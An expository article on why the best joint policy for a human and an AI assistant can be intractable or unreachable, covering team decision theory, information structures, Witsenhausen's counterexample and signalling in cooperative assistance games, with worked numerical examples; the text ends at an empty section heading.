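# Why the best joint policy for a human and an AI assistant can be intractable or unreachable

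## Two agents, one objective, different information

Decentralized stochastic control is the study of how several decision makers should act on one system when chance affects it and each of them knows something different about it. Engineers use it for power grids, communication networks and fleets of vehicles. Its two-agent case also fits a person working with an AI assistant, where both want the same outcome but only the person knows what that outcome is. Even with a shared goal, the two can do much worse than a single planner who knew the person's wishes and chose both agents' actions.

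Suppose a person needs one of four documents, each equally likely, and can communicate with the assistant only by pressing one of two buttons. The assistant sees the button press and fetches one document. The pair score 1 if it is the right document and 0 if it is not. A planner who knew which document the person needed would score 1 every time, but the pair can average at most 1/2 because two buttons lead to at most two different documents. They reach this average if, for example, the person presses left for the first document and right for any other, and the assistant fetches the first document for left and the second for right.

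### Teams, rules and information structures

A team problem is a decision problem in which several agents share one objective but act on different information. The theory began in economics with *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955), which presented the team as a first, simple case for a science of organizations. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) laid the mathematical groundwork for teams whose members cannot affect one another's information.

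The agents in a team choose rules, not single actions. In the example, the person's rule assigns a button to each of the four needs, and the assistant's rule assigns a document to each of the two buttons. A joint policy, or policy pair, consists of one such rule for each agent. The person has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules and the assistant has 4² = 16, which makes 256 pairs. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, write θ for what the person privately knows, π_H for the human's rule, π_A for the assistant's and r for the common reward. The value of a pair is then its average reward over the possible θ:

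V(π_H, π_A) = E[ r( π_H(θ), π_A(π_H(θ)); θ ) ]

The assistant's rule takes the output of the human's rule as its input, so changing the human's rule changes both what the human does and the information the assistant acts on.

An information structure specifies who knows what when each decision is made, including what earlier actions reveal. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) follows the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen in writing the i-th decision maker's observation as y_i = η_i(ω, u_1, …, u_{i−1}), where ω is all the chance events and the u's are the earlier actions. Every action in this model has its own decision maker, so a person who acts on Monday and again on Tuesday counts as two, and whatever the person remembers overnight becomes part of the information structure.

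An information structure is dynamic if any agent's action affects another agent's observations, and static otherwise. Structures are also classified by how much a later agent knows of what earlier agents knew.

| Structure | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No agent's action affects another agent's observations. | Two friends read different weather forecasts and pack for the same trip without talking. |
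| Classical | Each agent knows everything that earlier agents knew. | One person works alone and keeps complete notes. |
| Partially nested | If an earlier action affects what an agent observes, that agent also knows what the earlier agent knew. | An editor receives a draft with all the author's notes; an illustrator, working separately, sees neither. |
| Nonclassical | An earlier action affects what a later agent observes, and the later agent does not know what the earlier one knew. | The assistant sees the button press but not the need behind it. |

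A static structure meets the partially nested condition trivially, since no action in it affects anyone's observations.

Definitions differ on whether a partially nested structure also requires the later agent to see the earlier action itself. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (2016) requires this, Yüksel and Saldi's definition does not, and *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) calls the stronger condition "strictly partially nested". The difference hardly matters for deterministic rules because team members can agree on their rules beforehand, as Ho and Chu pointed out in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (1972). An agent who knows what a predecessor knew can put that knowledge into the predecessor's rule and compute the action, so seeing the action adds no information. A partially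 nested team is therefore equivalent to a static one. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, Ho and Chu used this equivalence to show that the best rules are linear, up to a constant.

The argument requires deterministic rules, because an earlier agent that randomizes could take different actions given the same information. It also requires nested information, meaning that the later agent knows everything the earlier one knew. In a nonclassical structure, the later agent cannot reconstruct the earlier action from its own knowledge, so observing that action gives it new information. Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows that nonlinear rules can then outperform every linear rule.

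### Two kinds of optimum

A team-optimal pair is a joint policy that no other joint policy beats. A person-by-person optimal pair is weaker: neither agent can improve it by changing its own rule alone. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. (Control theorists usually state both definitions for a cost that the team minimizes; for a reward the inequalities turn round.)

Every team-optimal pair is also person-by-person optimal, because if one agent could raise the common payoff by changing only its own policy, the original pair would not be optimal. The converse is false, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves with a game in which each agent has only two actions. Suppose a person and an assistant must each use an old or a new file format, and both receive the payoff in the table.

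| | Assistant: old format | Assistant: new format |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: old format** | 0 | −5 |
| **Person: new format** | −5 | 10 |

If both use the old format, they score 0. If only one switches, the score drops to −5, so neither has a reason to switch alone, even though switching together would score 10. The gap has no limit, since the old-format pair would still be person-by-person optimal if switching together scored 1,000. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, likewise warn that in control problems generally, a person-by-person optimal strategy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

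The button example has a similar trap, even though it has no penalty for a mismatch. Suppose the person always presses left, and the assistant always fetches the first document, whichever button is pressed. They score 1/4, half of what they could get. The person cannot improve the score alone because the assistant ignores the buttons, and the assistant cannot because the presses carry no information about the need.

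### The assistance game

The formal model of a person with an assistant is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name in their title, or CIRL for short. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour.) The game consists of

- a set S of world states;
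- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and one for the assistant, A_A;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, where θ fixes what the human wants;
- one reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which both agents share;
- a prior distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and reward parameters, known to both;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

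First, s₀ and θ are drawn from the prior, and only the human observes θ. At each step, both agents see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. Both policies may depend on the whole history so far, and the human's may also depend on θ. The value of a policy pair is the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_A; θ) ]. Because the assistant's payoff is the human's actual reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though the reward has no separate term for teaching or learning.

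Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. θ is the weight the human puts on paperclips relative to staples. The human's two items are worth little compared with the robot's output, but they are the only evidence about θ that the robot gets.

In the original game, both agents move at once. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human moves first at each step and the robot sees that move before responding. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the world state and repeat a single exchange many times, and θ may change between rounds. The button example is one round of their game.

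All these versions have a nonclassical information structure, because the human's action affects what the assistant sees and the assistant does not know the θ behind it. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains, the assistant's belief about θ after an action therefore depends on the human's entire policy, not just on the action. For example, a press of the left button indicates that the person needs the first document only if they would have pressed right for the others. To interpret the press, the assistant needs to know what the person would have done if they had needed a different document.

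### Planning models and complexity classes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), one agent plans over time and sees the full state of the world, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the full state. It can still plan as well as its observations allow by keeping a belief, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in.

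A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several agents with one shared reward and separate observations. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) uses the running example of two robots that try to meet on a grid as soon as possible while each sees only its own position. Each robot needs a rule that maps its whole sequence of past positions to a next move. An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP in which θ is the only private information, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce it to a POMDP.

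Complexity theory classifies such problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the problem's description. It mostly studies yes-or-no questions, such as "does a joint policy worth at least 10 exist?" The class P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For a question in NP, a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. PSPACE limits memory to a fixed power of the input's length but doesn't limit running time. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

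Each class includes the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. According to Garrido-Merchán's survey, planning over a finite horizon is P-complete for an MDP, PSPACE-complete for a POMDP and, if the horizon is shorter than the number of states, NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP. Since P and NEXP provably differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP. These results describe the worst case, and a particular Dec-POMDP may be easy to solve.

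### Three losses

Now compare four values. V_full belongs to a planner who knows everything that the two agents know between them and controls both. V_team belongs to the team-optimal pair, V_comp to the best pair that feasible computation can find, and V_play to the pair that human and assistant actually end up playing. The whole shortfall splits into three parts:

V_full − V_play = (V_full − V_team) + (V_team − V_comp) + (V_comp − V_play)

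The first part, the information loss, is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the button example, and no algorithm or training can reduce it. Two more buttons would eliminate it because they would change the information structure.

The size of this loss depends on the payoffs as well as on the accuracy of each agent's information. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers who each choose between two doors, with a victim behind one of them. Each has a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose the team scores 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and some penalty if they split up. Both signals are right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. When the signals disagree, a planner who sees both can only guess which door to send the rescuers to, which averages 0. The planner's expected score is therefore 10 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 6.0. Rescuers who each follow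 their own signal split up 32 percent of the time. If the penalty is 2 points, they average 5.36, and the information loss is 0.64. If it is 20, they average −0.4, so they do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The information loss is then 6.0.

The second part, the computation loss, is what "intractable" refers to. With N possible values of θ, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) policy pairs in a single round. Four documents and two buttons give the 256 pairs above, which a computer can search almost instantly. Twenty documents and ten buttons give about 10³³. A large number of pairs does not by itself make a problem hard, since anyone can see a best pair for the buttons without a search. Hardness theorems concern rewards that offer no such shortcut. To isolate this difficulty, Ananthakrishnan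 and colleagues imagine a single player who chooses both policies, so that any remaining obstacle is computational.

The third part, the coordination loss, makes a good pair "unreachable". It can be large even when the other two parts are zero. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. In one training run both agents learn to send the first symbol, in another both learn to send the second, and each pair gets a perfect score. But when an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, they score 0.

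The same thing can happen with the buttons. Suppose the person presses left for the first document and right for everything else, while the assistant answers left with the second document and right with the first. Each rule belongs to some team-optimal pair, but together they never produce the right document, so the coordination loss is the whole 1/2 that was available. A designer can set the assistant's rule but not the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the optimal pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ, and they leave how a real human and robot would achieve that coordination to later work.

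## Witsenhausen's counterexample

A computer can list every policy pair in the button example and pick the best. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a two-agent problem that takes only a few lines to state, but nobody has yet found the team-optimal pair for the case researchers study most. His paper, *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that linear rules are not always good enough, even when the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

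### A cart in a corridor

Witsenhausen wrote of two controllers acting on an abstract state, but a physical picture helps. A cart stands in a long corridor, X₀ metres from the midpoint, where X₀ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A person sees exactly where the cart is and may push it u₁ metres, which brings it to X₁ = X₀ + u₁. An assistant must then reach for the cart. The assistant has only a blurry camera image, which shows the position as Y = X₁ + N, where N is normal noise with standard deviation 1. It reaches to the position u₂. The two share the cost

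J = E[ k²u₁² + (X₁ − u₂)² ]

The constant k sets the penalty for pushing relative to the penalty for missing the cart, and reaching has no penalty. The person's rule determines u₁ from X₀, and the assistant's rule determines u₂ from Y.

The information structure is nonclassical because the assistant sees the result of the push but not X₀. With full memory, the assistant would also know X₀ and, as *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) points out, could work out the cart's position exactly. The person would then never push, the assistant would never miss, and the cost would be 0. Since a planner who knows everything has zero cost, the team-optimal pair's entire cost comes from information loss.

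The only difficult part of the problem is choosing the person's rule. Once that rule is fixed, the assistant's best reply is to reach to the average position of the cart given the image, E[X₁ | Y], because the average minimizes the expected squared error.

### Why linear rules looked sufficient

When a single controller remembers everything, linear rules are optimal for problems of this type. The sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, and the best estimate of one such quantity from another is linear. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) describes how this led to the conjecture that linear rules would stay optimal with several controllers. Ho and Chu later proved the conjecture for partially nested teams.

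The argument fails in the cart problem because the person's rule determines the distribution of X₁. If that rule is nonlinear, X₁ is no longer Gaussian and may be much easier to guess. But when either agent's rule is linear, the other's best reply is also linear, so neither agent gains by switching to a nonlinear rule unless the other switches too.

### The standard case

Researchers usually test their methods on k = 0.2 and σ = 5. For these values, suppose the person's rule leaves the cart at X₁ = aX₀. The push is (a − 1)X₀, which costs k²σ²(1 − a)² = (1 − a)² on average, since k²σ² = 1. The assistant has to estimate a normal quantity with variance 25a² through unit noise, and its expected squared error is 25a²/(1 + 25a²). With t = 5a, the total is

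J = (1 − t/5)² + t²/(1 + t²)

The derivative is zero when (t − 5)(1 + t²)² + 25t = 0, and this polynomial factors into

(t² − 5t + 1)(t³ + t − 5) = 0

The cubic has one real root, t ≈ 1.52, which is a local maximum with a cost of about 1.18. The quadratic gives the two minima, t = (5 ± √21)/2, or a ≈ 0.958 and a ≈ 0.042. At both minima 1 + t² = 5t, so the assistant's error is t²/(5t) = t/5. Substituting this error into the cost gives J = 1 − t/5 + t²/25 = 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. The same steps show that the best linear cost is 1 − k² whenever kσ = 1 and k is below 1/2.

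The two minima have the same total cost but correspond to opposite plans. At a ≈ 0.958, the person barely pushes the cart, and nearly all the cost comes from the assistant's misses. At a ≈ 0.042, the person pushes the cart almost to the midpoint, where the assistant can hardly miss, so nearly all the cost comes from the person's effort.

Published tables give a different figure for the best linear cost. Mehmetoglu and colleagues print 0.961852, which cannot be right because a person who never pushes has a lower cost, 25/26 ≈ 0.961538. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) gives the corrected value of 0.96.

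Witsenhausen's nonlinear alternative is very simple. The person pushes the cart to +5 if it stands on the positive side and to −5 if it stands on the negative side. The average squared push is

E[(5 − |X₀|)²] = 25 − 10·E|X₀| + 25 = 50 − 50√(2/π)

because the average distance of a normal quantity from its mean is σ√(2/π). Multiplying by k² = 0.04 gives 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.40423. The assistant now only has to tell two positions apart that are ten metres from each other. An assistant who always reached for the mark on the side the image showed would pick the wrong one when the noise exceeded 5 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. The optimal reply, 5·tanh(5Y), hedges slightly when the image is near the midpoint, and its expected squared error is about 0.00002. The total is 0.40425, less than half of what the best linear pair costs.

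### Half a century of small improvements

Two marks are too few, because a cart at the midpoint has to travel five metres to either of them and a cart at 12 has to travel seven. More marks mean shorter pushes, but the assistant confuses marks that are too close together. With marks 6.6 metres apart, the average squared push is about 6.6²/12 ≈ 3.6, which gives a penalty of about 0.145, and noise makes the assistant mistake a mark for its neighbour about once in a thousand tries.

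Most of the later progress came from tuning this trade-off. Bansal and Başar (1987) kept two marks and moved them in to ±5√(2/π) ≈ ±3.99, the average distance of the cart from the midpoint. Deng and Ho (1999) used two marks on each side. Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli (2001) trained neural networks on the problem and found that the steps should slope slightly, so the person should push the cart close to a mark but leave it a little towards the side it came from. Lee, Lau and Ho (2001) and Li, Marden and Shamma (2009) refined this shape with other search methods. In *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) alternated between the two rules, improving each while holding the other fixed. They started from a large k and lowered it gradually to keep the search from settling early on a poor pair of rules. Mehmetoglu and colleagues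 added randomness to the person's rule, gradually removed it, and found a fifth step on each side.

| Pair | Cost of pushing | Cost of missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear pair, a ≈ 0.958 | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.96 |
| Best linear pair, a ≈ 0.042 | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen (1968), marks at ±5 | 0.40423 | 0.00002 | 0.40425 |
| Bansal and Başar (1987), marks at ±3.99 | 0.36338 | 0.00163 | 0.36501 |
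| Deng and Ho (1999) | 0.13949 | 0.05307 | 0.19256 |
| Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli (2001) | | | 0.1701 |
| Lee, Lau and Ho (2001) | 0.13188 | 0.03543 | 0.167313 |
| Li, Marden and Shamma (2009) | | | 0.167079 |
| Kron and colleagues | 0.13485 | 0.03208 | 0.166925 |
| Mehmetoglu and colleagues | | | 0.166923 |

The last four rows differ by less than 0.25%. Tseng and Tang (2017) improved on these figures with a local search algorithm, and more recent work has had goals other than beating the record. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, reach 0.1712 by solving equations that any person-by-person optimal pair must satisfy. Lu and Li ran their own search to test a theorem and reached 0.1736.

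*Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020), an earlier paper by the same team, lists a cost of 0.166927 for one pair, but that figure comes from random samples. The same table puts the best linear cost at 0.9587, below the true linear minimum of 0.96, so the table's sampling error is far larger than the gaps between the records.

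*Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025) examines why sloped steps work. When misses matter most, the person should put the cart exactly on a mark, so that the assistant has only a few positions to tell apart. When pushing is heavily penalized, it is better to push by one of a few fixed distances, so the cart's final position still varies one for one with its starting position. The sloped step is a compromise between the two. Rules close to this shape are locally optimal, according to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016).

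In the standard case, a linear pair of rules has a cost of 0.96. Missing information accounts for at most 0.167 of that, and the remaining 0.79 or more comes from considering only linear rules.

### How far from optimal?

In other cases linear rules do far worse. As k shrinks, with σ = 1/k, the best linear cost, 1 − k², approaches 1. If the marks are d metres apart, the pushing cost is about k²d²/12, and the chance of confusing two marks falls roughly like exp(−d²/8). If the person lets d grow slowly as k shrinks, both the pushing cost and the missing cost go to zero. The ratio of the best linear cost to the best nonlinear cost therefore has no upper limit, as Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999.

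*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives the example k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear pair has a cost of almost 1, while evenly spaced marks 9.92 metres apart have a cost of 0.00089, over a thousand times lower. Grover, Park and Sahai also proved that no pair can have a cost below 0.00032 for these values, so the evenly spaced marks are within a factor of three of the optimum. Over all values of k and σ, they found numerically that the cost of the best evenly spaced marks is never more than eight times the lower bound they proved.

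This is a strong guarantee for such a simple rule, especially since a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete. But it is loose for any one case. In the standard case, it would allow an optimum as low as about 0.02, far below the records in the table. Lee, Lau and Ho's rules are widely thought to be close to optimal, but a guarantee within a factor of eight is far from a proof of that.

Rotkowitz showed that linear rules are optimal, and easy to find, if the team minimizes the worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance instead of the average cost. The control theorist John Doyle asked whether Witsenhausen's problem was still relevant given this result. Grover and colleagues reply that the worst-case version makes the team prepare for the least favorable combination of starting position and noise. In practice, engineers usually know roughly how large the noise is. Grover and colleagues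 say that even when only a bound on its size is known, rules with marks can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

### The exact boundary of the linear region

Linear rules are still optimal for some values of k and σ. If the penalty for pushing is high enough, for example, the person should hardly push, and moving the cart onto marks doesn't help. For decades nobody knew exactly where the linear region began.

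The most useful tool for this question is a reformulation by Wu and Verdú (2011). Instead of a rule for the person, they choose the distribution Q that the cart's position should have after the push. If P is the original normal distribution, the lowest possible cost is

J* = min over Q of { k²·W₂²(P, Q) + mmse(Q) }

Here W₂²(P, Q), the squared Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average squared distance the carts can be moved to turn P into Q, and mmse(Q) is the average squared error of the assistant's best guess. On a line, moving the carts in the way that achieves this minimum keeps them in order, so under the person's best rule, a cart that starts to the right of another never ends up to its left. Wu and Verdú showed that, for large σ, linear rules are not optimal when k is below about 0.564, but they did not show that linear rules are optimal above that value.

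In October 2026, Lu and Li proved where the boundary lies. Linear rules are optimal if and only if k is at least

k_c(σ) = (2 − q)·√(1 − q²), where q is the solution between 0 and 1 of σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

This formula applies for σ above 1/2. For smaller σ the threshold is 0, so linear rules are always optimal. At σ = 5 the equation gives q ≈ 0.0194 and k_c ≈ 1.980, and as σ grows the threshold rises towards 2. The standard case, with k = 0.2, is far inside the nonlinear region. When k is at or above the threshold, the best pair is unique, and the person leaves the cart at αX₀, where α solves k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

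One of the proof's two parts shows where linear rules fail. Suppose the person's best rule were linear, or became linear for carts very far from the midpoint. Now suppose the person instead pushes every cart that starts beyond a distant point T to one mark at cT, a little further out, and the assistant reaches for that mark whenever the image shows a cart close to it.

- Most carts beyond T start only just beyond it. Under the linear rule each of them costs about k²(1 − α)T² in pushes and misses together. Under the new rule each costs about k²(c − 1)²T², which is less if c < 1 + √(1 − α).
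- The assistant will sometimes reach for the mark when the cart is elsewhere. If c > √(α² + 1/σ²), such mistakes become negligible compared with the number of carts beyond T, provided T is large enough.

A linear rule can therefore be optimal only if no c satisfies both conditions. For k = 1 and σ = 5, α is about 0.9985 and any c from 1.019 to 1.038 satisfies both, so the linear pair is not optimal. Lu and Li used Wu and Verdú's formula to compare the normal distribution that the linear rule produces with every other Q. They found that the normal distribution is always best when no such c exists. Together, these results show that a linear rule is optimal exactly when no c satisfies both conditions.

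This result contradicts claims in earlier papers. Telsang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that k = 1, σ = 5 was known to lie in the linear region, and they placed k = 1, σ = 1 there as well, citing Wu and Verdú. The threshold for k is about 1.98 at σ = 5 and 1.57 at σ = 1, so nonlinear rules are optimal in both cases. Zhao and colleagues made the opposite error, concluding from simulations at σ² = 10 that linear rules are suboptimal for every k. By the theorem, linear rules are optimal there once k² reaches about 3.8.

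Such mistakes are easy to make numerically, because near the boundary the advantage of a nonlinear rule may come entirely from carts that start extremely far out, which almost never happens. Lu and Li searched for better rules at 106 points below the curve and found improvements at only 39. They found none at the 86 points above it.

### Rules that no simple formula can describe

Lu and Li proved that, below the curve, no optimal rule for the person is "tame", which is a stronger result than nonlinearity. In mathematical logic, a function is tame if its graph is definable in some extension of ordinary real arithmetic where every definable set of numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials and functions made of finitely many straight pieces are tame. The sine function on the whole line is not, because it crosses zero at infinitely many separate points.

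The proof uses the ratio f(x)/x, where f(x) is the position to which the person's optimal rule moves a cart that starts at x. If f were tame, this ratio would eventually stop oscillating and approach a limit. But the argument about distant marks rules out any such limit below the curve. The ratio must therefore oscillate between two different values forever, as it would if f were an endless staircase whose steps widen in proportion to their distance from the midpoint.

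Every rule in the table of records has finitely many straight pieces and is therefore tame, so none is exactly optimal. Adding more marks or finer slopes would not change that. Lu and Li conjecture that this complexity is a serious obstacle to writing down an optimal pair, or even to proving what its cost is.

The theorem shows that no simple rule is exactly optimal. As Lu and Li say, it does not show that simple rules perform poorly. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) had already proved that rules with finitely many output values can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost. How many pieces a rule needs to get within, say, one percent of that cost is a separate question.

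### A person and an assistant

In the cart problem, as in assistance, a person knows something, puts effort into acting on it, and leaves an assistant to finish the task with only an imprecise view of the result. The problem also shows that a good joint policy can include actions that look wasteful on their own. Pushing a cart from 3 metres to 6.6 makes it easier to reach only for an assistant who knows where the marks are.

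The parallel is weaker elsewhere, because in an assistance game θ is fixed and the person's actions can only reveal it. In the cart problem, the assistant has to hit X₁, which the person can move, so the person can make the task easier as well as send information about it. The person is more like someone who files papers in a few standard folders so that an assistant can find them than someone who explains which paper they need.

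The corridor is also infinitely long, whereas no real person has needs of unlimited size. The proof that optimal rules are not tame depends entirely on what happens at arbitrarily large distances. If the needs and actions are finite in number, an optimal pair is a finite table, though finding it may take a long time. But marks keep their advantage over linear rules even without the far ends of the corridor. In the standard case, most of that advantage comes from carts within two or three standard deviations of the midpoint.

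The counterexample also has only one exchange. An assistant who watched several pushes towards the same goal could average out much of the noise. Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a longer chain, but each stage has a new controller who does not receive the earlier observations. Their model fits a series of assistants with no shared notes better than it fits one assistant with a memory.

The person could try to fix this by telling the assistant where the cart is. Rotkowitz and Lall showed that linear rules become optimal again if the message is instant and perfect. But Martins found that when the message is noisy, nonlinear rules that ignore it can beat linear rules that use it. Grover and colleagues added that this advantage can be arbitrarily large for any fixed channel quality.

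Finally, both agents know σ and the size of the noise, which a good spacing for the marks depends on. They also know each other's rules, and the marks are useless without that knowledge. Suppose the person in the standard case adopts Witsenhausen's marks at ±5 while the assistant still assumes that the person never pushes, and so reaches to 25/26 of the position in the image. The person's effort adds 0.404 to the cost and the misses still add 0.962, for a total of 1.366, which is higher than if the person had left the cart alone. If instead the assistant expects marks and the person never pushes, the cost is about 10.

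## Signalling: when an action also informs

Pushing the cart to a mark takes effort, and it is worthwhile only because the assistant can then work out where the cart is. Control theorists call this signalling. An agent chooses an action partly for what another agent can infer from it, though the action still affects the world directly. *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues) defines signalling as communication through control actions.

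Signalling came into control theory from several fields. Ho, Kastner and Wong (1978), in *Teams, signaling, and information theory*, tried to unify team theory, Shannon's theory of communication and the economics of market signalling. Park and Sahai (2013), in *An approximate solution to the decentralized two-controller infinite-horizon scalar LQG problem*, credit Ho, Kastner and Wong with tracing the need for nonlinear rules to signalling.

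Wolitzky's game theory lectures, *Signaling Games* (2024), give the decision to go to college as an example of a signal that affects payoffs directly. A student and an employer want different things, so the employer may believe the signal only because it is hard to fake. Members of a team have no reason to deceive each other, so their signals don't need to be hard to fake. If a signal lowers the team's payoff, they would prefer a message that carries the same information without lowering it.

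### When there is a reason to signal

An agent has an incentive to signal if

- it knows something useful that the other agent does not know;
- the other agent sees some trace of its action before acting;
- the other agent's best action depends on what the trace reveals.

Signalling requires all three conditions. When team members act simultaneously, as in Radner's static teams, nobody sees a trace of another member's action in time to respond to it. In a partially nested team, the later agent already knows whatever the earlier action could reveal. And if the assistant in the button example could fetch only one particular document of the four, the person would gain nothing by pressing a button.

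In a linear system, the system matrices determine whether one agent's action affects what the other observes. Suppose the state follows x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂ + noise, and agent 2 observes C₂x_t plus noise. Agent 1's action adds B₁u₁ to the next state. After l further steps, it contributes AˡB₁u₁ to the state and C₂AˡB₁u₁ to agent 2's observation. Agent 1 can therefore signal to agent 2 with a delay of l + 1 steps if the matrix C₂AˡB₁ is not zero. Mahajan and colleagues state this condition for both directions. *Distributed Stochastic Control* (Gattami, 2006) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for eliminating the incentive to signal, in terms of how the parts of the system are connected.

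An incentive to signal usually makes linear rules suboptimal, but Park and Sahai mention exceptions that Bansal and Başar found, in which the costs happen to match the noise in a way that makes a linear rule best.

In *Signaling for Decentralized Routing in a Queueing Network* (2014), two controllers, each attached to its own service station, decide where to route work to keep holding costs down. Each has information the other lacks and learns from the other's routing decisions. A routing decision therefore serves control, communication and estimation at once, and the best decision for the queues alone may be a poor way to inform the other controller.

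### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is small enough to solve completely. The human makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Choice | Value of the human's items | Value of the assistant's items |
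|---|---|---|
| Staples only | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) |
| Equal numbers of each | 1 | 50 |
| Paperclips only | 2θ | 90θ |

The assistant's best response is easy to work out. The assistant learns nothing more after it has seen the two items, and every value in the table is linear in θ, so it only needs m, the average of θ given what it saw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for games in which the assistant finishes the task alone. Here, 90 staples beat the mixture when 90(1 − m) is above 50, which means m is below 4/9. By symmetry, 90 paperclips are best when m is above 5/9, and the mixture is best in between.

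Now suppose the human ignores the assistant and makes the two items that are worth most, which are two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. The assistant's expected value for θ is then 1/4 or 3/4, so it makes 90 more of the same kind. Together they make 92 items of the preferred kind. The larger of θ and 1 − θ averages 3/4, so the expected total value is 92 × 3/4 = 69.

This plan loses value when the human has almost no preference between the two products. At θ = 0.49, the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. If the human could signal for that by making one of each, the human's output would be worth 0.02 less, but the assistant's would be worth 4.1 more.

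So let the human make one of each whenever θ is between a and 1 − a, for some a below 1/2, and two of the preferred kind otherwise. The middle range is symmetric, so its average is 1/2 and the assistant answers with 50 of each, for a total of 51. The expected total is

V(a) = 2 ∫₀ᵃ 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51(1 − 2a)
  = 184a − 92a² + 51 − 102a
  = 51 + 82a − 92a²

The derivative, 82 − 184a, is zero at a = 41/92 ≈ 0.446. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, the interval that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report for the optimal pair. At its lower end, 92 staples are worth 51, the same as the mixture. The expected total is 51 + 82²/(4 × 92) ≈ 69.272.

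Signalling helps only if the human reserves it for weak preferences. V(a) is above 69, the value without signalling, when a is between 36/92 ≈ 0.391 and 1/2. If the human signals over the whole middle third (a = 1/3), V is about 68.11, which is worse than not signalling.

A planner who knew θ and controlled both agents would do slightly better. The human would always make two of the preferred kind, for an average reward of 1.5, and the assistant would make the mixture exactly when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, for an average reward of 67.778. The total is 69.278.

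The information loss is 69.278 − 69.272, or exactly 5/828 ≈ 0.006. The computation loss is zero, because the best pair of policies can be found with a few lines of algebra. But if the human and the assistant end up with the plan that ignores signalling, the coordination loss is 25/92 ≈ 0.272, which is 45 times the information loss. Nearly all of the possible loss in this example therefore depends on whether they come to treat one paperclip and one staple as a message.

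### How the pair can stay at 69

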